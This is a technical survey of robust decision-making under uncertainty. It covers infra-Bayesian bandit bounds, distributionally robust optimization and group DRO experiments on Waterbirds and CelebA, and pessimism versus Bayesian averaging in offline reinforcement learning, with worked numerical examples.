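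Their upper and lower bounds do not match. In one case, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds and the lower bound as T^(1/2). If the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, the bounds still show which problems allow regret to grow more slowly than some power of T below 1. For linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension of the laws from quadratic to linear.

They also cover reinforcement learning in episodes, where each action affects the situation the agent faces next. With S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, regret over T episodes is at most about H × √(S³AT). An earlier bound grew faster with T, as T^(2/3), but more slowly with S. If both bounds use the same payoff scale and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 50 million episodes for 10 situations and 5 actions.

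### Computation and tests

These results limit how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which an efficient algorithm keeps regret to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each law consists of linear equations that meet a further geometric condition.

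Their simpler algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the region the agent has learned to expect, the agent enlarges the region to include it. This happens only about log n times, so the regret over T rounds is roughly n × log n for the blocks that enlarge the region plus T/√n for the rest. The best block length is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret grow at the same rate. The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T with an algorithm that ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

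Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Examples are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and giving the set of arms flat faces, as in a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known law is easy but learning the law is hard. If the list of arms is short, however, an efficient algorithm for ordinary adversarial bandits is enough.

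Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. It stores only the corners of its credal sets that can affect a minimum. In a bandit problem with ambiguity, it had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents. This is encouraging, but worst-case regret is the measure the agent is designed to improve, so the comparison does not show how much average reward it gives up.

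They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one behind. The agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy in this setting. All of these problems are stateless, meaning that an action does not change the situation in which the agent makes its next choice.

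For problems where actions have lasting effects, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T with a reasonable dependence on the numbers of situations, actions and steps. Even the traffic lights fall outside the case Kosoy and Pathak solved. Each light's duration and each road's traffic has its own upper and lower limits, so the arms and outcomes form boxes instead of balls. Waiting time is also not linear in the duration of a red light. A city with three roads may be small enough to solve by brute force, but a real city would need an efficient method, which these papers do not provide.

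## What has distributionally robust optimization shown?

Infra-Bayesian agents exist only for small problems, but planners have used worst-case methods on practical problems since the 1970s. Their work gives a clearer idea of the downsides of caution and when it is worthwhile.

### The price of robustness

In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a way to plan when the numbers in a problem are uncertain. The planner finds a range for each number and assumes they all take their worst values at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim measured how much value a plan loses this way in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). In one example, a planner wants the most valuable load from 200 items, with a weight limit of 4,000. Each item may weigh up to 10 per cent more or less than its estimate. A planner who trusts the estimates can load items worth 5,592, but the load will be too heavy about half the time. A planner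 who uses Soyster's method never exceeds the limit and loads items worth 5,283, which is 5.5 per cent less.

Bertsimas and Sim let the planner set a budget for how many items may be at their heaviest at the same time. With a budget of about 37, the load is worth 5,506, or 1.5 per cent less than the maximum, and the chance that it is too heavy is at most 0.6 per cent. This is nearly as safe as planning for every item to be at its heaviest, and it loses less than a third as much value.

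The budget can be small because independent errors tend to cancel out, so it needs to grow only with the square root of the number of items. To keep the chance of overloading below 1 per cent, the planner needs a budget of about 34 for 200 items and about 105 for 2,000. But if every item weighed 10 per cent more than its estimate because of a faulty scale, the errors would not cancel, and only Soyster's plan would be safe.

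### Taking the worst case over data

Machine learning has a similar problem, except that the uncertain quantity is a whole probability distribution. Training normally means choosing a model's parameters to minimize its average loss, or error, on a set of examples. This works well if future data resemble those examples. Distributionally robust optimization instead chooses the parameters θ that minimize

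Robust loss(θ) = maximum over all Q in the ambiguity set of (expected loss of θ when the data follow Q)

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the ambiguity set as a family of distributions consistent with what the planner knows. Each distribution is a hypothesis about future data and each choice of θ is an action, so taking the worst case over the ambiguity set is taking the worst case over a credal set, with losses in place of payoffs.

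Three kinds of ambiguity set are common. Suppose a shop must decide how many newspapers to order and has seen demand for 10, 20 and 30 copies equally often.

- A divergence ball contains every distribution that the shop can reach by changing the frequencies of what it has seen, up to some limit. Demand for 30 copies might become twice as common, but demand for 40 has a probability of zero.
- A Wasserstein ball limits how much probability moves and how far. Moving the one third of probability at 30 copies to 40 costs 1/3 × 10, or about 3.3, so a ball with a radius of 4 includes a world in which the shop sometimes needs 40 copies.
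- A set of group mixtures keeps the data in known groups, such as weekdays and weekends, and allows any proportions of the groups. Demand on a typical weekend stays as the shop observed it.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) note in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that Wasserstein balls can protect a classifier against inputs slightly altered to cause a mistake, while divergence balls protect it against changes in how often each kind of example occurs. With group mixtures, the worst case is always a single group, just as the worst weighting of M1, M2 and M3 was always a single model.

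### Why a small ball penalizes variance

For some divergence balls, the worst case has a simple formula. Let m be the average loss and s the standard deviation of the losses. An imagined opponent multiplies each example's weight by a factor r, and the factors must average one. The opponent must also keep the Pearson divergence, which is the average of (r − 1)², at or below δ (delta).

The opponent raises the expected loss by the average of (r − 1) × (loss − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed √δ × s. The opponent reaches that limit by making r − 1 proportional to how far each loss lies above the average, so

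Robust loss = m + √δ × s

The formula holds as long as no weight would have to fall below zero, which is why it applies to small balls. A planner who uses a small ball therefore minimizes the average loss plus a penalty for uneven losses.

The same formula works for payoffs if the planner subtracts the penalty. In the original payoff table, Bold has an average of 79 and a standard deviation of 43.9, while Moderate has an average of 54.5 and a standard deviation of 11.7. The planner picks Bold when δ is below about 0.58, Moderate up to about 4.4, and Safe above that.

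The right δ depends on which risk the planner wants to guard against. If the only risk is that a finite sample misrepresents a stable world, δ can shrink in proportion to 1/N for N examples. The penalty is then proportional to s/√N, like an ordinary margin of error. If the world itself may change, δ should stay fixed, because collecting more data before the change doesn't remove that risk. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the average loss and the penalty on held-out data, then choosing the δ that gives the preferred balance between them.

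Another method starts from the size of the smallest group the planner wants to protect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, point out that if every group makes up at least a tenth of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the worst tenth of all examples. Minimizing that average, called the conditional value at risk at 10 per cent, therefore limits the average loss of every such group, even if group membership is unknown. But the share this argument recommends can be too small in practice. In their image dataset, the smallest group was about 0.8 per cent of the data, but training on the worst 10 per cent gave the best results for the worst group.

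### When robust training changes nothing

Robust training can fail by giving the planner the same classifier as ordinary training would. Hu and colleagues proved this for divergence balls when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Every mistake then has the same loss, so the worst case depends only on how many mistakes there are. If δ is 1, a classifier that is wrong on 10 per cent of the data has a robust error of 0.1 + √(0.1 × 0.9), or 40 per cent, and one that is wrong on 8 per cent has a robust error of about 35 per cent. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest robust error, unless the ball is so large that the robust error reaches 100 per cent.

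Training usually requires a smoother loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more. Hu and colleagues show that, for two-class problems, robust training with such a loss amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to unusual examples but no better suited to changed conditions.

This happens because the opponent can reweight every example separately, so Hu and colleagues restrict it to reweighting groups. Suppose one group makes up 90 per cent of the data. One classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of each group, and a second is wrong on 5 per cent of the large group and 55 per cent of the small one. Both have an average error of 10 per cent, and an opponent that can reweight single examples raises both to 40 per cent. If the opponent can reweight only the groups, the first classifier's error stays at 10 per cent and the second's rises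 to 25 per cent.

They compared the three approaches on eight datasets, using simple linear classifiers and allowing for changes in how common each class is. Unrestricted robust training had a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight. On five, it was also worse under the shift in class frequencies that it was supposed to withstand. Group-based training usually did much better under that shift, but with a higher average error. On a dataset of printed letters, it raised the average error from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent and lowered the error under the worst shift from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent.

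### Waterbirds and blond men

The best-known experiments with groups are in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" suggest a contradiction but are an unreliable clue.

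Each combination of a correct answer and a misleading feature forms a group. The training algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight for every group. It multiplies a group's weight by an exponential function of its current loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and then adjusts the network most strongly on examples from the groups with the highest weights. The figures below are accuracies on new data, in per cent, for whichever group fares worst:

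| Training settings | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Ordinary | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Stopped early | Ordinary | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Stopped early | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

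With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference elsewhere. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group, which left group DRO little to improve. But a network that classifies all 1,387 blond men in the training set correctly can still misclassify new ones.

A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it gets some examples wrong. With ordinary training, it then does poorly on the rare groups, because they add little to the average loss. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups. With early stopping, this reduced average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

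Accuracy still dropped more from training data to new data for small groups than for large ones. In the Waterbirds network trained with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. When C is 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 images and about 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7.

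A simpler method would be to give rare groups more weight from the start and then average as usual. If the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed set of weights leads to the worst-case solution, much as a least favourable prior does, but neural networks don't meet that condition. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the robust choice has a loss of at most 0.6 on either point, while minimizing any weighted average leads to a loss of 1 on one of them. A similar gap appears in the minimax theorem when an agent can't randomize. In the paper's experiments, weighting groups by the inverse of their size was 3.4 points behind group DRO on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on MultiNLI.

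### Is simple balancing enough?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with more careful tuning in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each one five times, and added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to identify toxic comments. Their simplest method discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

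| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sample groups equally | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discard data until groups are equal | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averaged 82.2 per cent and group DRO 81.3, a difference well within the variation between runs. Discarding data was also about seven times faster. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data works. It proves that, for one kind of linear classifier, balancing helps the worst group when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

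Ordinary training also did far better here than in the earlier experiments, where its best accuracy for the worst group was 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.8 on CelebA. Group DRO's original advantage was therefore probably due in part to poor tuning of ordinary training. Having group labels when choosing among the trained networks mattered most. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

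The need for labels limits all these methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO, unlike some newer methods, requires labels for every training and validation example. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that even with labels, a group with few examples gives only a rough estimate of its distribution. Someone must also think of the misleading feature in advance. For example, taking the worst case over backgrounds does not help if the network relies on the photographer's watermark.

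### Mislabelled data

Without group labels, a robust method has to focus on the examples with the highest losses, and some of those are mislabelled. Suppose that 95 of 100 training examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other 5, which are mislabelled, have a loss of 4. The average loss is 0.295, and the mislabelled examples have 5 per cent of the weight. Training on the worst 10 per cent selects the 5 mislabelled examples and 5 correctly labelled ones, with an average loss of 2.05. The mislabelled examples then have half the weight, and they have all of it if training uses only the worst 5 per cent.

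Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Two robust methods performed worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds of 200, each time choosing those that an ordinary network fitted worst. Both robust methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, the robust methods' performance deteriorated badly, while that of ordinary training hardly changed.

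Their remedy, DORO, drops the examples with the highest losses at each training step before taking the worst case over the rest. In the example with 100 points, dropping the worst 5 per cent removes all the bad labels. Dropping only 2 per cent leaves three of them, with about 31 per cent of the weight in the worst tenth of what remains. These are the results for the worst group, in per cent, when the robust methods use conditional value at risk:

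| Dataset | Ordinary training | Robust training | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Robust training reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 95.0 to 82.8 per cent, a much larger drop than group DRO caused with group labels. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to select the best network, and said that selecting it without them was very hard.

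DORO can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare but genuine one. If the five examples with a loss of 4 were correctly labelled photographs of blond men, DORO would drop the people the method is supposed to protect. This is less of a problem when the groups are known. If the five bad labels belong to a group of 50, they get at most 10 per cent of the weight, even when that group is the worst.

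The guarantee for DORO is also loose. Zhai and colleagues bound the true loss of the worst group by the larger of two terms, one of which depends only on the noise, the size of the smallest group and how large losses can be. If 1 per cent of the data is bad, the smallest group is a tenth of the total and the root-mean-square loss is at most 1, that term is about 3. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes the algorithm because it has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

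A rule milder than the strict worst case still needs a filter for outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) trains models with a form of smooth ambiguity aversion and finds that outliers still have too much influence, so it also discards a chosen share of the worst-fitting examples.

### Bayesian ambiguity sets

Planners with little data may want to build the ambiguity set from a Bayesian model instead of the raw observations. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) puts a divergence ball around each possible parameter value's distribution. It finds the worst expected loss in each ball and averages these losses, weighted by the posterior. This average has the same form as the infra-Bayesian score, with each ball as a law.

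When data were limited, this method had lower costs on new data than a plain Bayesian average or a divergence ball around the observations. It did better than a Wasserstein ball around the observations if the planner had assumed the right family of distributions, but worse if not, because a ball around a badly wrong model may not contain the true distribution.

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, use a single ambiguity set for the whole posterior instead of a separate ball for each parameter value. They propose two ways to build it. One is a ball around the posterior predictive distribution, the forecast the mixture rule would use. The other contains every distribution whose posterior-averaged divergence from the candidate models is small enough.

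Suppose the shop thinks the chance of high demand is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal posterior weight, so its forecast is 0.5. If the divergence is relative entropy and the radius is 0.1, the ball around the forecast allows any chance from 0.28 to 0.72. The set based on average divergence allows only 0.42 to 0.58, because even a chance of 0.5 has an average divergence of 0.087 from the two models. With a radius below 0.087, that set is empty. A planner therefore can't expect the same radius to give the same caution with both sets.

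Dellaporta and colleagues show that, for many common families of distributions, a computer can solve the resulting problems in one stage. Their methods performed better than the earlier Bayesian approach on the newspaper problem. For choosing an investment portfolio, their methods were about as robust as that approach but faster.

### Training language models

Researchers now use these methods at several stages of training language models. *RobustDebias* (2026) defines groups by the demographic terms in each sentence, such as gendered or religious words, and trains against the worst group to reduce bias. *BalDRO* (2026) applies the worst case to unlearning, or making a model forget particular material. It also describes earlier work in which robust objectives reduced the harm from noisy human preference labels. Zhai and colleagues found the opposite when they flipped labels on COMPAS, so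 the effect of label noise probably depends on how much weight a method gives to the worst-fitting examples.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, let the groups change during training. They sort mathematics problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved each one in at least one of eight attempts, and move a problem when its success rate clearly changes. Bins with higher losses get more weight. The objective is approximately

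Soft worst loss = (1/η) × ln(sum over all bins of exp(η × loss of the bin))

This is close to Hansen and Sargent's exponential penalty, applied to losses. It is never below the worst bin's loss and exceeds it by at most ln(number of bins)/η (eta). With ten bins and η at 10, the excess is at most about 0.23. A lower η spreads the weight over more bins.

Researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7 to 55.7 per cent for the smallest model, from 56.3 to 63.7 per cent for the middle one and from 62.0 to 67.6 per cent for the largest. In a separate test, accuracy on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent.

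A variant kept the weights unchanged and gave harder bins more attempts per problem, while keeping the average number of attempts fixed. It did about as well as reweighting. In theory, each bin's attempts should be proportional to the square root of the variance of its training signal. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and the average is four attempts, the easy bin should get two and the hard one six, which reduces the overall variance by a fifth compared with giving each bin four.

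Average performance rose too, so there was no visible trade-off here between average and worst-case performance, probably because the model had already solved the easy problems and had little left to learn from them. The results are evidence that the method directs effort well, but they don't show whether the model does better when the mix of problems changes. Panaganti and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate the performance of all the methods.

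Noise is a bigger difficulty when the groups' losses come from only a few samples. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model to imitate three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. Plain group DRO gave more weight to whichever subject showed the largest gap between the student and its teacher, relative to the gap early in training. It ran into three problems:

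- The worst subject changed 52 times in 145 training steps, and on more than half of the steps without a spike, its lead over the next was smaller than the noise.
- A brief spike raised the gap for code to about 30 times its usual level. The weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high, because the algorithm multiplies each new weight by the old one and so never forgets a spike.
- A subject that had improved a lot and then slipped back got less protection than one that had barely improved.

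Chen and colleagues redesigned the method to change the weights only slightly when differences are within the noise, to limit the effect of any single measurement, and to define the worst subject as the one that has fallen furthest below its own best level. This definition is a little like minimax regret, which also ignores losses that no choice could avoid. On a test of competition mathematics, the redesigned method scored 26.7 per cent, compared with 23.9 for plain group DRO and 23.3 for a fixed mix of subjects. Across six tests, its average rank among seven methods was 1.5, and plain group DRO's was 3.4.

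They also corrupted the code teacher partway through a run, which inflated the measured gap for code about 2.5 times. Over the next 30 steps, the share of training on code stayed within about 0.01 of its normal level on average. A competing method that favours the fastest-improving subject cut code to 18 per cent of training in the last 20 of those steps. The run was short, and the comparison did not include plain group DRO.

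Chen and colleagues also removed each of the three changes in turn. The average score over the six tests fell from 32.9 to 32.3 per cent without the adjustment for noise, and to 32.6 without the limit on single measurements. It stayed at 32.9 without the worst-case step. They ran each variant only once, but on this evidence, the gain over plain group DRO came mainly from handling noise better and hardly at all from protecting the worst subject.

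## What has offline reinforcement learning shown about pessimism and averaging?

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a record of past decisions, with no new trials during training. Most such records show only what happened after the actions that someone chose, so they are less useful than a shop's record of past demand, from which it can work out what any order would have earned. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as possible uses. In all three, people are part of the environment, so accurate simulators are hard to build and experiments can do harm. An offline learner also can't ask a mentor for help, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could.

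### Models that fit the same record

Suppose the fishery manager has records only from years when the quota was Safe. Safe brings the same payoff under every model, so the records fit all three equally well and the weights never change. An agent that averages still picks Bold, and one that takes the worst case still picks Safe, however many years pass.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty set" for the plausible models that agree with the record about the situations and actions it contains. These models can make very different predictions about other situations and actions. Nobody can list them all, so researchers usually train an ensemble, a collection of neural networks fitted to the same record. The networks tend to agree about actions that are common in the record and disagree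 about the rest, so the standard deviation of their predictions is a rough measure of how uncertain the agent should be about an action.

### How choosing the best estimate inflates it

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that option, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that 100 treatments each cure half of all patients, and the data include four patients for each treatment. The chance that all four recover is 1/16, so about six treatments will have a perfect record. An agent that picks one of these will expect it to cure every patient, but it will cure only half of them.

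An agent that averages over hypotheses can avoid this mistake, but only with a suitable prior. If its prior is equivalent to having seen 100 earlier patients, half of whom recovered, four recoveries in a row raise its estimate of the cure rate only from 50 to about 52 per cent. If it instead starts out treating every cure rate as equally likely, the same four recoveries raise its estimate to 83 per cent.

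The inflation is worse when an agent takes a sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning usually estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose all rewards are really zero, every situation offers two actions, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the larger one is too high by 0.5 on average. Each step adds this error to the discounted errors from later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total error is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, although the true value is zero.

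An agent that can act would try the overrated action, get less reward than it predicted, and correct its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so it needs some other protection against overestimates.

### Robust decision processes and penalties

A decision process is a model that gives, for each situation and action, the reward and the probabilities of what comes next. A robust decision process has a set of such models instead of one. Write J(π, m) for the total discounted reward that policy π can expect under model m. The agent chooses the policy with the highest

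Worst(π) = minimum over all models m in the set of J(π, m)

This is the worst-case rule with whole policies as the actions, and the uncertainty set serves the same purpose as an ambiguity set. Jiang and Xie note that research on robust decision processes usually takes the set as given and studies how to compute the answer. In offline learning, the agent must also build the set from data.

The exact minimum is hard to compute in large problems, so many methods subtract a penalty at each step instead:

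Value of an action = reward − λ × U + γ × value of the best next action

U is the uncertainty about the action, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and γ is the discount factor. Lowering estimates in proportion to uncertainty is called pessimism.

Ni and colleagues show how such a penalty is related to a worst case. The worst case is the one in Hansen and Sargent's method, applied at every step, with α as the price that the imagined opponent pays for changing the probabilities of what comes next. If V is the value of the next situation, the agent's score for it is

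−α × ln(average of exp(−V/α)) ≈ average of V − (variance of V)/(2α)

The approximation is good when α is large enough to keep the opponent from changing much. Otherwise, subtracting a simple penalty can give a much higher score than the worst case it approximates. In the payoff table, Bold's exact score at α = 20 was about −4, but the average minus the variance divided by 40 is about 31.

Most methods also depart from the derivation by measuring disagreement among several models, whereas the variance in the formula comes from chance events within a single model. Ensemble disagreement is a convenient substitute, but the formula does not prove that it is the right one.

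Some methods use no penalty and ignore any next action missing from the record. Ni and colleagues prove that this too is a worst case over a set of models, in which an unrecorded action may bring the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every such action has a value of −100, so an agent that reasons this way will never try an unrecorded action.

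### A thousand trials against four

In this example, there are two treatments, and the penalty for each is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of patients who received it. This penalty is at least as large as the standard error of the observed cure rate. The last column shows the average under a prior that treats every cure rate as equally likely.

| Treatment | Record | Observed rate | Rate minus penalty | Average under a uniform prior |
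|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 cures in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.584 | 0.600 |
| Second | 3 cures in 4 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

A pessimistic agent picks the first treatment, while an agent that averages picks the second. Neither has miscalculated. Under the uniform prior, there is about a two in three chance that the second treatment's true cure rate is above 0.6. The pessimistic agent gives up that likely gain to avoid relying on data from four patients.

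This penalty is too small when there are many options. Among the 100 treatments that each cure half of all patients, any that happened to cure four out of four has a penalized rate of 0.75, so a pessimistic agent would prefer it to the treatment with 600 cures in 1,000. To prevent this, the 0.5 in the penalty would have to rise above about 0.85. The theory accounts for the number of options by making the margin of error grow with the logarithm of the number of policies considered.

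### What the data must cover

The main theoretical argument for pessimism concerns coverage, which is how well the record represents the situations and actions that a policy would meet. Jiang and Xie measure it with a ratio:

C(π) = maximum over all situations and actions of (how often π would meet them) / (how often they occur in the data)

C is 1 for the policy that produced the record, and infinite for a policy that would do something the record never shows. With n observations, the limits on how far the agent falls short of a comparison policy are roughly proportional to

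- without pessimism: √(highest C of any policy considered / n)
- with pessimism: √(C of the comparison policy / n)

Without pessimism, the agent needs data that cover every policy it considers, because any policy with little data could look best by luck. A pessimistic agent gives such a policy a low score. It can then do much worse than another policy only by greatly underestimating that policy, which can't happen if the data cover it well. So the agent does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover, even if they don't cover the best policy overall.

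Pessimism can greatly reduce the data needed for a guarantee. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and each sequence of choices leads somewhere different. There are about a million sequences, so in any record at least one sequence makes up no more than a millionth of the data, and the highest C is at least a million. If half the record follows one good sequence, C for that sequence is 2. Guaranteeing a result close to that sequence's would then take about 500,000 times as much data without pessimism as with it. The guarantees only limit how badly each method can do, and a method without pessimism may do much better than its guarantee.

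Jin, Yang and Wang published an influential pessimistic algorithm in 2021. It works backwards from the last step, subtracts a margin of error from each action's estimated value, and chooses the action with the highest result. If every margin is large enough to cover the error in its estimate, the agent falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the expected total of the discounted margins along that policy's path. In the example with two treatments, the margin for the first is 0.016, so if the margins are large enough, the agent's choice is at most 0.032 worse than the first treatment, whatever the second is like.

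Jiang and Xie explain that valid margins are available for linear regression but hard to obtain for neural networks. Researchers often treat a network's last layer as a linear regression and compute margins from that, which breaks the guarantee. The theorems also assume that the candidate value functions include the true one, and often assume more than that. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy, and not deploying the policy if coverage is poor.

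### Pessimism about what?

In most of reinforcement learning, maximizing reward and minimizing regret are the same thing. Jiang and Xie note that they differ under pessimism, just as they did for Savage. They also describe another option, which Bhardwaj and others studied in 2023, in which the agent judges each policy by its worst-case gain over a fixed reference policy.

Suppose the fishery manager has always used the Moderate quota. Compared with Moderate, Bold gains 40 under M1 and 25 under M2 but loses 70 under M3. Safe loses 30 under M1 and 25 under M2 but gains 10 under M3. The worst case is a loss of 70 for Bold and 30 for Safe. Moderate scores zero under every model, so it has the best worst case and the manager keeps it.

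An agent that uses this rule never does worse than the reference policy if the true model is in the set, because it can always keep that policy and score zero. That guarantee appeals to a company or hospital that already has a working policy. The rule also makes the choice depend on past habits, so a manager who had always used Safe would keep using it.

### CQL, MOPO and RAMBO

Most of the well-known pessimistic methods date from 2020 or later. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, estimates the values of actions without a model of the world. MOPO and MOReL, from the same year, train an ensemble of world models and let the agent practise in them. MOPO lowers the agent's reward wherever the models are uncertain and limits each imagined run to one to five steps. MOReL is harsher, giving the agent a large penalty and ending the run when the models disagree too much about an action.

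RAMBO (2022) is closer to a true robust decision process than methods that use a fixed penalty. It keeps training the world model while the agent learns, and pushes the model towards predictions under which the agent does badly.

Ni and colleagues collected published scores for these methods on 12 simulated walking and running tasks from the D4RL benchmark, where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. CQL averages 61.6, MOPO 70.3 and RAMBO 68.9. The best conservative method in the comparison, VIPO (2025), averages 83.6. RAMBO comes closer to taking the worst case than MOPO, which uses a simple penalty, but it did not score higher.

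Methods without pessimism have done well when data were plentiful and varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained on 50 million recorded steps of Atari play surpassed the policy that produced the data, and MuZero Unplugged performed strongly with 200 million. On the usual benchmarks, which have much less data, MBPO, which has no penalty, does worse than MOPO, which has one, although both train on short imagined runs. Coverage theory predicts this pattern.

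### Averaging and adapting

The Bayesian alternative applies the mixture rule to whole policies, weighting each model by its posterior probability. The agent does not know which model is true but can learn more as it acts, so the best policy depends on everything the agent has seen since it started, not only on its current state.

The fishery manager can use this over ten years. Suppose one year of Bold is enough to reveal which model is true, and a bad year does no lasting damage:

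| Plan | M1 | M2 | M3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every year | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Bold every year | 1,000 | 800 | −500 | 790 |
| Bold once, then whatever is best | 1,000 | 800 | 220 | 862 |

The plan that adapts has a higher average than choosing Bold every year and is far less dangerous. Its worst result is 220, only 80 below the worst result of choosing Safe every year. A manager who compares complete plans by their worst case would still choose Safe every year, because its worst result is 300. Adapting would be worth much less if one year of overfishing could destroy the stock.

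Ni and colleagues ran a small experiment of the same kind. An agent had 100 turns to choose between two arms. The first paid out half the time, and the training data covered only that arm. The ensemble's members disagreed about ten times as much about the second arm as about the first. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent chose the first arm every time, however good the second one was. Without a penalty, the agent learned to try the second arm briefly and then keep whichever was better. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the second arm was worse, and much more when it was better. For example, trying an arm that pays out 20 per cent of the time for ten turns loses three payouts on average compared with staying on the first arm, while switching to an arm that pays out 80 per cent of the time gains up to 30.

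They also prove that averaging beats the worst case by a definite margin in some problems. In the proof, a model that matches the data perfectly but is wrong elsewhere can make the worst case's coverage ratio infinite, even if the model has very little posterior weight. Averaging limits that model's influence. But their guarantee for averaging requires the data to cover, on average over the posterior, both the best policy and the policy that averaging selects.

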